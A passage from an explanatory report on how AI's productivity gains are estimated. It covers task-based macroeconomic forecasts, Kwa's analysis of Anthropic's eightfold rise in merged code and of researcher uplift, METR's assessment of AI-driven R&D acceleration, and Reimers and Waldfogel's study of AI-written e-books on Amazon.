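This approach answers METR's objection only if someone knows the share of occasions on which people use AI. Korinek and colleagues put it at 10% for mid-2026. They started with surveys in which about a fifth of firms used AI, then lowered the figure because those firms use it for only some of their work. The 10% is therefore a reasonable guess, and nobody has measured the share directly.

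### The forecasts of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel

Two forecasts from 2024 differ by a factor of ten although they use the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs of Acemoglu and of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both forecasts multiply the share of tasks that AI could affect, the fraction of those that would be profitable to automate within ten years, the average cost saving, and labour's share of costs in the affected work:

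| | Tasks AI could affect | Profitable fraction | Cost saving | Labour share | Rise in total factor productivity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

The tenfold gap comes from differences in three inputs that are multiplied together. Aghion and Bunel's share of tasks is three times Acemoglu's, their profitable fraction is 2.2 times as large, and their cost saving is 1.5 times as large.

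*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment with translators, reports that Acemoglu took his share of tasks from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, and his cost saving from two experiments, one with call centre workers and one with people doing office writing. Those two experiments used AI systems from 2022 or earlier.

Tamkin and McCrory's estimate fits the same scheme. It amounts to 11% of tasks times a gain of 1.61 in logarithms times a labour share of 0.6, which gives 10.6%. AI affects 4.6% of tasks (20% × 23%) in Acemoglu's estimate and 30% in Aghion and Bunel's. Tamkin and McCrory's overall gain is higher than either of theirs because the gain per task is so large, not because AI affects more tasks. With Acemoglu's 27% gain per task in place of 1.61, the result would be only 1.8%.

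None of these calculations accounts for future improvements in AI models. Merali (2025), in a later paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to include them. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some with one of 13 AI models and some without AI. Each additional year of model development cut the time a task took by about 8%. Assuming this progress continues, Merali used Acemoglu's framework to estimate that US productivity could rise by about 20% over ten years. Participants had only a standard chat window with few tools, so the experiment may understate what AI agents can do.

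### Converting time saved into productivity

A 40% time saving is a 67% productivity gain. If a letter used to take ten minutes and now takes six, someone can write ten letters an hour instead of six. The general formula is:

productivity gain = 1 ÷ (1 − time saved) − 1

In the supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out that Acemoglu, and separately Aghion and Bunel, treated a 40% time saving in a writing experiment as a 40% productivity gain, directly comparable to a 15% increase in customer service output. Across seven studies, the average effect is 37% using the published figures and 57% after converting them all into increases in output. For the programming experiment by Peng and colleagues, a 56% time saving becomes a 126% increase in output.

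It is easy to mistake a percentage increase in completed tasks for an equal percentage saving in time. Tamkin and McCrory list earlier trials as finding time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, but 26% matches the increase in completed tasks found by Cui and colleagues, which would be a time saving of 21%. This doesn't affect Tamkin and McCrory's own estimate, because they take the logarithm of the ratio between task times with and without AI.

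How much to correct a forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In Aghion and Bunel's forecast, the affected work makes up 17.1% of all costs (60% × 50% × 57%). If people do the same amount of each task as before (an elasticity of 0), costs fall by 17.1% × 40% = 6.8% and productivity rises by 7.3%, so the original figure was nearly right. With an elasticity of 1, the gain is 9.1% (1.67^0.171 = 1.091). Replacing 40% with 67% in the original formula gives 11.4%, which is correct only if the elasticity is 2.

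The correction changes Acemoglu's forecast only slightly in absolute terms. His 27% is roughly the average of the call centre and writing results. Using logarithms for both would raise that average to about 33% and his ten-year forecast from 0.66% to 0.8%. The correction matters much more for the speedups estimated from Claude conversations, where an 80% time saving is a 400% gain in output per hour.

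### New tasks have no weight in the formula

Hulten's formula multiplies each task's gain by its share of costs before AI, so a task nobody did then, like the software engineer's data dashboard, adds nothing to the total.

The methods behind all the estimates above exclude such gains. Acemoglu's main forecast and Aghion and Bunel's cover only existing tasks, and Merali uses the same framework. Tamkin and McCrory, like Appel and colleagues, use O*NET's fixed list of tasks. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that the gains they estimate come from doing existing tasks faster, whereas the largest gains from electricity and computers came from reorganising production. Their figures also leave out any effect of AI on the pace of scientific research.

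Korinek and colleagues include new tasks for workers, but only to move work from machines back to people. In their modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates. Each new task costs as much as the tasks people still do and adds nothing to the variety of what the economy produces. New tasks therefore affect wages and employment in their model, but a product that nobody could make before doesn't count as a gain.

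New tasks do affect the Anthropic estimates in another way, because some of the conversations are probably about Cadillac tasks. If a teacher has Claude write materials that would take 4.5 hours to write without AI, the time saving counts toward the median for curriculum development even if no teacher would have spent that long on them. Tamkin and McCrory then apply that median to the hours teachers spent on curriculum development before AI. The estimate thus weights speedups on new tasks by the time spent on old ones, and can be above or below the true gain in value.

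## Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

The estimates from Claude conversations start from how much faster people do each task. A firm that keeps good records can start from the other end and count how much more its staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, does this for the company's own engineers. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day as they had before coding agents. (To merge code is to accept it into the company's shared codebase.)

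### What Anthropic counted

The article describes its baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. Kwa, who analysed the figure in a July 2026 note for METR, uses 2021 to 2024. Lines per engineer were flat over those four years, so using 2024 alone would give nearly the same baseline. Including 2025 would raise it, because output had already begun to climb. Kwa reports that output reached 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

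The figure is an average over "active contributors", meaning everyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months. Anthropic writes of the "typical engineer", but a few very prolific people can raise an average, and so can a change in who is counted. Suppose 50 engineers each merge 100 lines a day and another 50 people merge almost nothing, so the average is about 50 lines. If the occasional contributors stop coding altogether, they drop out of the count a year later and the average doubles, though nobody writes more than before. If salespeople start coding, the average falls. Kwa doubts that either effect is large.

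In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported that the company's engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day as they adopted Claude Code. If this increase has the same baseline as the 2.5-fold rise in lines of code, which Anthropic doesn't say, the average pull request had become about 1.5 times as long.

A later study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted agents, so the increase doesn't come only from hiring different people. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts commits per engineer at 5.1 times their December 2025 level. A commit is a saved set of changes, which may be one line or thousands. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, but the engineers chose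 when to adopt them, so it wasn't a randomised trial.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa tries to estimate by how much.

### From lines of code to a researcher's output

Kwa wants to know the researcher uplift, meaning the number X for which AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything X times as fast. This is value uplift applied to research. Kwa presents the model as a personal opinion with which others at METR disagree. It assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives:

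researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83x

This is the square-root formula from the example of the software engineer's day. The researcher still spends half their time coding and does as much other work as before, but produces eight times as much code.

The bounds from that example also apply here and don't require a formula for value. Coding time can at most double, from half the day to all of it, so AI must make coding at least four times as fast to produce eight times the output. Old-task uplift is then at least 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5) = 1.6x. Without AI, today's code would take eight half-days, or four days, and today's other work would take at most one more day, so new-task uplift is at most 5x. If lines are a constant unit and researchers divide their time well, the answer is between 1.6x and 5x.

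### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Kwa narrows this range by trying different elasticities of substitution between code and other work in the CES formula. The coding speedup per hour, g, is unknown. It is linked to the observed output M and the uplift U by:

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

For each elasticity σ, only one speedup is consistent with an eightfold rise in output. The last column below shows what the uplift would be if the 8x were instead a measured speedup per hour of coding.

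| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 8x output | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if output rose 8x | Uplift if coding speed rose 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x | 2.18x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.83x |
| 1.5 | 5.7x | 70% | 2.86x | 3.66x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 4.50x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | 5.70x |

If the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers move the time AI saves them on coding into other work. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding enormously faster. If the elasticity is high, researchers move more of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough for the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel.

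A measured speedup doesn't include how much more code people found worth writing, which heavily affects the uplift. Output reflects both the speedup and how people use it, so Kwa prefers output as a measure, as long as researchers spend their time where it is most valuable.

The cancellation is so close partly by luck. Near an elasticity of 1, the effect of a different elasticity on the logarithm of the uplift is approximately:

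β(1 − β) × (½(ln M)² − ln M) × (σ − 1)

The middle bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At 8 it is only 0.08, so raising the elasticity by 1 changes the uplift by about 2%. By the same formula, output is the more robust measure only when M is above e, or about 2.7, though Kwa says it always is. If output had risen 2.5-fold, the uplift would be 1.45x at an elasticity of 2 and 1.72x at 0.5. Over the same elasticities, a 2.5x coding speedup would give a slightly narrower range, from 1.50x to 1.75x.

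An eightfold rise is also evidence about the elasticity. If each piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would free only half the day, so researchers could at most double their output of both. Kwa considers it implausible that coding is more than 23 times as fast as before or now takes less than 17% of researchers' time. These limits imply an elasticity of at least 0.5. Anthropic could narrow the estimate by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

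### How much time went to coding before AI

The model is much more sensitive to the share β than to the elasticity. Kwa sets β at 50% throughout, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. With the same eightfold output, a share of 30% gives 8^0.3 = 1.9x and a share of 70% gives 8^0.7 = 4.3x, a far wider gap than between the results for elasticities of 0.5 and 3. Nobody has published the actual share.

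Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, planning, writing or anything else that isn't code. If AI made all that work 1.3 times as fast, the central figure would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x.

### Whether a line of code is a constant unit

Everything so far treats a line written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2023. The number of lines is somewhat related to the amount of work done. When METR compared one staff member's committed lines in January 2026 with estimates of how long each day's work would have taken by hand, the lines explained about 46% of the variation from day to day. That is a moderate fit, but one person's data from one month can't show whether the relation stays the same as AI writes more of the code.

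AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks with and without AI. Their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83x as a central value and calls it sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives 4.4x, which lowers the Cobb-Douglas uplift to 2.1x.

Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and later models don't seem much more verbose, so most of the later rise to 8 times the baseline should be real. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on an impression of the newer models. Kwa also concedes that code could become more bloated once people have no time to read it. That may be happening, since Wilmers and colleagues found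 that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

Another difficulty is that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code that runs a large experiment. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two kinds before AI, an eightfold rise in total lines requires AI to make low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Researchers then produce about twelve times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. Because the two kinds substitute poorly for each other (Kwa uses an elasticity of 0.5), the value of all the code rises only 6.2 times, and researcher uplift is 2.49x. If low-stakes code took 30% to 90% of coding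 time before AI, uplift ranges from 2.66x to 2.33x. Dividing the line count by 1.83 as well lowers uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

Some of the new code may come from the Cadillac tasks described in earlier sections and be worth very little. In Kwa's pessimistic case, AI speeds up these tasks more than 20 times, but the code they produce is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Anthropic gives an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were clearly useful, but presumably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

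Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar argument on its blog in October 2025. It guessed that engineers' productivity might not even double when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that developers at good firms are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. The Korean summary of Anthropic's October study partly supports the objection, since engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human-written code. But a working dashboard can stay in the codebase for years even if nobody looks at it. Kwa warns against subtracting too much for low-value code, because the CES formula already assumes that extra code becomes less valuable as the amount of code grows.

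People may also write code because they enjoy it. This is a harder problem for Kwa's method, which infers the value of code from the time people spend on it. In one row of the table, AI makes coding 5.7 times as fast and researchers now spend 70% of their time on it. If they shifted their time to coding because extra code is valuable (an elasticity of 1.5), their uplift is 2.86x. If instead the elasticity is 1 and they shifted because coding with agents is fun, they still produce eight times as much code but only 0.6 times as much other work, so their uplift is √(8 × 0.6) = 2.2x. The code counts and time records would be identical in both cases. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI improves, whereas verbosity is closer to a constant factor.

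Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, a colleague who worked on METR's early-2025 trial, also finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggests that code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the rest might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much real code. The next table combines these corrections with different values for the share of time that went to coding before AI, using the Cobb-Douglas formula:

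| Assumption about the eightfold rise | Real increase in code | 30% coding | 50% coding | 70% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts in full | 8x | 1.9x | 2.8x | 4.3x |
| AI uses 1.22 times as many lines | 6.6x | 1.8x | 2.6x | 3.7x |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| AI uses 2.57 times as many lines | 3.1x | 1.4x | 1.8x | 2.2x |
| Rush's suggestion | 2.5x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.9x |

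Kwa's "over 2x" is well supported if coding used to take most of a researcher's day. But if coding took only 30% of the day, no row in the table reaches 2x unless AI also helps with the other work.

### What the staff report

Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks.

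The staff's 4x estimate is hard to reconcile with Kwa's assumptions. If coding took half the day, even instant coding would give an old-task uplift of only 2x. To reach 4x, AI would also have to make everything else at least twice as fast. Kwa's formula gives 2.4x for that quarter's 5.8-fold code output. AI may well help with more than code, as Kwa notes, but the staff may also be overestimating the uplift. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4x and cites METR's finding that developers misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) had earlier criticised another survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

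Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from newer internal models. No published line count covers the same date.

### Researcher uplift and the pace of AI research

In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. This can be true even if its researchers are 2.83 times as productive. Researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, and an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week still takes a week when AI has written the code in an hour. Labour is one input to progress and computing power (compute) is another. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

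pace of progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83x raises the pace by 2.83^0.55 = 1.77x. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5x. Arguably, 1.77x is not "well short of" 2x, but Anthropic made its statement before the eightfold quarter was over. The first quarter's uplift of 2.4x gives a pace of 1.6x, which fits better. The staff's median answer of 4x would give 2.1x, so under this formula that answer and Anthropic's statement can't both be right.

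Kwa says Anthropic's compute triples every year. By the same formula, that raises the pace by another 1.6x annually. Anthropic's statement leaves this out because it covers only the part of the acceleration due to AI.

By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the speedup with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

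METR measured the pace by how quickly Anthropic's models improved on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

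Whether this agrees with Kwa's estimate depends heavily on the assumptions used. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace by about 1.7x. Greenblatt's formula then gives a researcher uplift of 2.7x, close to Kwa's 2.83x. But Cotra points out that models also improve because companies train them with more compute, so better methods account for only part of normal progress. To double overall progress, researchers would have to find better methods two to three times as fast. Cotra treats labour and experimental compute as equally important, so the required uplift is the square of that figure, or 4x to 9x. It may now be around 10x, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

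Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues by contrast that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this compute would explain part of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for experimental compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If the share were exactly half, AI would have multiplied the pace by 1.45, which under Greenblatt's formula would require a researcher uplift of only 2x.

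## The tripling of new books on Amazon

A line of code has no price, so it is hard to tell from a count of lines what the extra code is worth. Books are easier to study because readers choose among them and leave traces of what they chose. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used such traces to estimate what readers gained when AI made books cheap to write. Monthly releases of e-books on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. Yet AI books raised consumer surplus from new books by only about 7% in 2025. (Consumer surplus is what readers would have paid, less what they did pay.)

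### Counting releases and detecting AI text

Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon for English-language e-books by category and month of publication. They found about 100,000 releases a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Annual releases grew less, from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025 (2.4 times as many), because monthly releases were still climbing during 2025. Travel books grew most, with nine times as many releases in the peak month of 2025 as in the peak month of 2022.

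Counts of ISBNs, the book trade's standard identification numbers, don't show the start of this increase, because people who self-publish e-books often don't get one. The number of ISBNs issued fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

To find out how many of the new books contained AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified its preview as fully human. This rule counted mixed previews as AI, but they made up only 5% of the sample. The share of AI books was close to zero through 2022, then averaged 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

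The growth in new books provides a simple check on these shares. If human authors had kept releasing books at the 2022 rate and AI accounted for all the growth, the AI share in 2025 would have been (3.08 − 1.29) ÷ 3.08 = 58%, close to the detector's estimate. But a preview can't reveal AI text later in the book, and no detector can show whether an author used AI to work out the plot.

### Ratings as a measure of quality

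Reimers and Waldfogel use "quality" to mean whatever makes people choose a book. They had no sales figures for most titles, so they used the number of ratings each had received instead. Among older e-books with estimated sales, the correlation between the logarithms of ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months, so ratings are a usable but noisy substitute for sales.

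Older books have also had longer to collect ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore recorded how many ratings each book had in February and again in April 2026, worked out how quickly books of each age gain ratings, and projected how many each book would have six years after its release.

Among books in the same category and month, those with AI text had 61% fewer projected ratings. They also had fewer stars on average (4.22 against 4.46) and cost about half as much. Part of the gap is due to who uses AI. New authors used it far more than established ones, and established authors used it more if their earlier books had few readers. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the AI books from 2025 had about 29% fewer ratings.

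Average quality can fall while the number of good books rises. If 100 out of 1,000 new books used to be worth reading and now 150 out of 3,000 are, a book picked at random is less likely to be good, but readers have more good books to choose from. Seth and Andrey, in *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about the study, call this having more "shots on goal". So far the extra books have produced modest successes. Faster growth in a category did not detectably improve its 200 most-rated releases each month, but it did improve the books ranked below them.

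### Reservation prices and new-goods bias

A matched-model index, which compares only products on sale in both periods, can't capture any of this because a new book has no earlier price. Statisticians can track the book's price once it is on sale, but they miss what readers gained when it became available, an error called new-goods bias. For a faster laptop, they can estimate the missing price by regression on the machine's features. This method is less suited to novels because few readers choose them by measurable features such as page count.

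In 1940, the economist John Hicks proposed a solution, which was to use a product's reservation price for the period before it existed. The reservation price is the price at which demand for the product would have fallen to zero. The product's arrival then counts as a price cut from the reservation price to the price in the shop.

Suppose a guidebook to a small town goes on sale at $5 and sells 100 copies. At $9 nobody would buy it, and between the two prices demand changes in a straight line. The most eager buyer gains almost $4, and the least eager gains almost nothing. The total gain is the area under the demand curve and above the price paid:

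½ × ($9 − $5) × 100 = $200

The Laspeyres index understates this figure and the Paasche index overstates it, as they did for the engineer's data dashboard. The Laspeyres basket contains no guidebooks, because nobody bought one in the earlier period, so it gives a gain of zero. The Paasche basket contains 100, each $4 cheaper than before, so it gives a gain of $400. The average of the two, $200, is exactly right here, but only because the demand curve is a straight line.

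Nobody observes a reservation price, so economists have to estimate a demand curve from the prices at which people bought, and then extend it up to the price at which they would all stop buying.

### Hausman's breakfast cereal

The classic attempt is *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996), which studies Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. General Mills already sold ordinary Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios when it introduced this cereal in 1989, so one might expect the new variety to be worth very little to anyone.

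Hausman had 137 weeks of supermarket checkout data from seven American cities. He estimated demand at three levels: how much cereal people buy, how they divide their spending among adult, child and family cereals, and which brand they pick within each group. This structure lets a brand compete more closely with similar brands than with the rest. He then raised the price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in the model until the brand's predicted market share reached zero, which happened at about twice the actual average price of $3.48 a pound.

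From this, with some simplifying approximations, Hausman concluded that the consumer price index for cereal might be about 25% too high because it ignored new brands. When a company adds a brand, it can also raise the prices of its existing brands, because some of the customers they lose will switch to the new one. After accounting for this, Hausman estimated that the gain to consumers was 85% as large as in his first calculation, and that the index was about 20% too high.

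The most obvious weakness is the extrapolation. Hausman's data begin after the launch, so they contain no period without the product, and $7 a pound is far above the average price shoppers faced. His estimate of the reservation price therefore depends heavily on the shape he assumed for the demand curve.

Hausman's method of separating supply from demand is also open to doubt. Shops may raise prices when demand is strong, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this problem, he used price changes in other cities, assuming that changes common to all cities come from costs such as ingredients. This works only if local promotions and surges in demand are unrelated across cities. A national advertising campaign could raise demand and prices everywhere, which would make the estimated reservation price too high. Hausman reports that cereal companies spent $20 million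 to $40 million on advertising and promoting a new brand in its first year.

Generalizing from one cereal to the whole index is even bolder. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios took 1.6% of cereal sales, but of the roughly 190 brands launched between 1980 and 1992, only two had more than 1% of the market by weight at the end of that period. Companies had withdrawn more than half of them by then.

### Feenstra's correction for new varieties

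With three million new books a year, nobody is going to estimate a separate demand curve for each. The economist Robert Feenstra found a shortcut in 1994 that needs only the share of spending on new products and the elasticity of substitution, σ. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, set it out as follows:

corrected index = matched-model index × (λ₁ ÷ λ₀)^(1/(σ−1))

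Here λ₁ is the share of this period's spending that goes to products also on sale in the last period, and λ₀ is the share of last period's spending that went to products still on sale now. New products lower λ₁ and vanished products lower λ₀. If new titles take 5% of spending and old ones neither vanish nor change in price, the index becomes:

- at an elasticity of 2: 0.95^(1/1) = 0.950, a fall of 5%
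- at an elasticity of 5: 0.95^(1/4) = 0.987, a fall of 1.3%

The 5% is evidence of only a small gain if buyers switch easily between titles, because even a slight advantage is then enough to win that much of their spending. If they switch reluctantly, a book must offer them a lot to win the same share, so the 5% is evidence of a larger gain.

The formula uses the CES assumption, under which demand shrinks as the price rises but never reaches zero. The reservation price is infinite. The area under the curve is still finite as long as the elasticity is above 1, but Diewert and Feenstra concede that an infinite price "seems high" and that the method may overstate the gain. Hausman later suggested a cautious alternative, which is to draw a straight line that touches the demand curve at the observed price and measure the triangle beneath it. For new titles with 5% of spending, the two methods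 give:

| Elasticity | Fall in the index, Feenstra's formula | Fall in the index, straight-line demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The estimate depends as much on the shape of the demand curve as on the elasticity. A linear demand curve with an elasticity of 2 gives the same estimate as Feenstra's formula with an elasticity of 5.

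The gap can be wider in practice. Diewert and Feenstra applied the CES formula and a more flexible one to 19 kinds of frozen orange juice in a single Chicago-area shop, and the CES gains were about six times as large. Most of the excess arose because CES allows only one elasticity for all products, while demand for the new varieties was about three times as elastic in the flexible model. That model has many more numbers to estimate, so Diewert and Feenstra think statistical offices could realistically use only CES.

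Unlike orange juice, a thriller is something people rarely buy again once they've finished it, so readers move to new titles every year even if those are no better than the old ones. Because e-books seldom go out of print, the formula would count this shift as a gain from new varieties. To measure AI's effect, an analyst needs to compare this year's new books with the new books there would have been without AI.

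### Where the 7% comes from

Reimers and Waldfogel make that comparison with a nested logit model, a standard way to infer how much people like products from how often they choose them. It has four steps:

1. They give every American ten occasions a year to choose a book. On each occasion the reader picks one of that year's new releases or does something else, which includes reading an older book. The projected ratings stand in for the number of times readers chose each title.
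2. They work backward from each title's share of these choices to its average appeal, δ. This takes price into account, since a cheap book attracts more readers than the same book at a higher price.
3. They set a number between 0 and 1, here called ρ, for how closely new books compete with one another. At 0, a reader who can't have one new book is no more likely than anyone else to pick another. Close to 1, almost all such readers would. They use 0.443, from their own earlier work on book reviews.
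4. They calculate consumer surplus with all the year's new titles and again with only the human-written ones.

Surplus is proportional to:

ln(1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−ρ)))^(1−ρ))

The results depend a good deal on ρ:

| ρ | Gain from AI books, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| 0.443 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 3.2% |

There is less going on here than the model suggests. As long as new releases take a small share of all the reading occasions, the formula reduces to one with two inputs, ρ and the share of new-book readership that goes to AI books, a:

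gain ≈ (1 − a)^−(1−ρ) − 1

All three results for 2025 are consistent with AI books, which were 53% of new titles, getting about 12% of readers. Converting that share into a gain requires an assumption about ρ, which measures how closely books compete. With ρ at 0.443, the gain is (1 − 0.118)^−0.557 − 1 = 7.2%. This has the same form as Feenstra's correction with an elasticity of about 2.8, but the gain is a percentage of the surplus from new books rather than of spending.

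The 7% covers only books released in 2025. If new releases provide a fifth of the value readers get from all books, the gain on reading as a whole is about 1.4%. The 7% estimate also attributes to AI the entire value of every book found to contain AI text, including those their authors would have written anyway, but none of the value of books in which the detector missed AI text.

Other versions of the study reach similar conclusions. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the January version, reports a gain of about 5% for the 2023 to 2025 releases combined. Surplus would have dropped by 13% if quality had fallen as it did but the number of books had not increased. In the abstract of a retitled version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel call the gain modest and give no percentage.

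### Titles, revenue and surplus

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on revenue in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They had daily sales data from a large publisher for 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book, not just a preview, through the AI detector Pangram, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it.

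| Measure | AI books' contribution | Books covered |
|---|---|---|
| Titles released | 53% of titles | All Amazon categories, 2025 |
| Titles released | 20% of titles | Self-published genre fiction, 2023 to early 2026 |
| Sales revenue | 11% of revenue | Self-published genre fiction, 2023 to early 2026 |
| Consumer surplus | 7% more than from human-written new books alone | All Amazon categories, 2025 |

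The two shares of titles differ partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that hardly sold and didn't count those with only a little AI text. Fiction also contains less AI text than travel or computing books.

A productivity figure based on the number of titles would credit AI with more than doubling the output of new books in 2025, since AI books outnumbered human-written ones. Many of these AI books have few or no readers. *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article by Krass for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a man who has 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT, some of which have yet to sell a copy.

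Revenue sensibly gives such books no weight, but it can miss benefits to readers. If a reader spends $5 on an AI novel instead of $5 on another novel, total revenue is unchanged even if the reader likes the AI novel better. If the AI novel costs $3, revenue falls. Dividing revenue by a price index corrects for this only if the index is free of new-goods bias. Suppose AI books take 11.3% of spending, as in the fiction sample, and nothing else changes. Feenstra's formula then lowers the price index by 11.3% at an elasticity of 2 and by 3% at an elasticity of 5. For the same revenue, measured output would be 13% higher in the first case and 3% higher in the second.

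### Revenue taken from other authors

Consumer surplus leaves out what happens to authors. Reimers and Waldfogel report that AI hasn't displaced authors who were active before 2023, meaning that these authors haven't released fewer books. They released more from 2024 on. But their books can still lose readers, and the nested logit model implies that they did. Out of every 100 choices of a new book in 2025, about 88 went to human-written titles, compared with about 93 if there had been no AI books. So nearly half of the AI books' readership came from other new books, and human authors lost between 5% and 6% of theirs. This estimated loss follows from setting ρ at 0.443, and Reimers and Waldfogel did not observe it directly.

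Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for the loss in sales data. In their most striking comparison, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold over the period while revenue grew only 9-fold. This is weak evidence, because the data include only books released since January 2023, so both figures start near zero. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. By the tenth quarter, 1,000 books are on sale and quarterly revenue has risen from $10,000 to $28,000. Revenue per book has fallen from $100 to $28, although the release rate and what each book earns over time have not changed.

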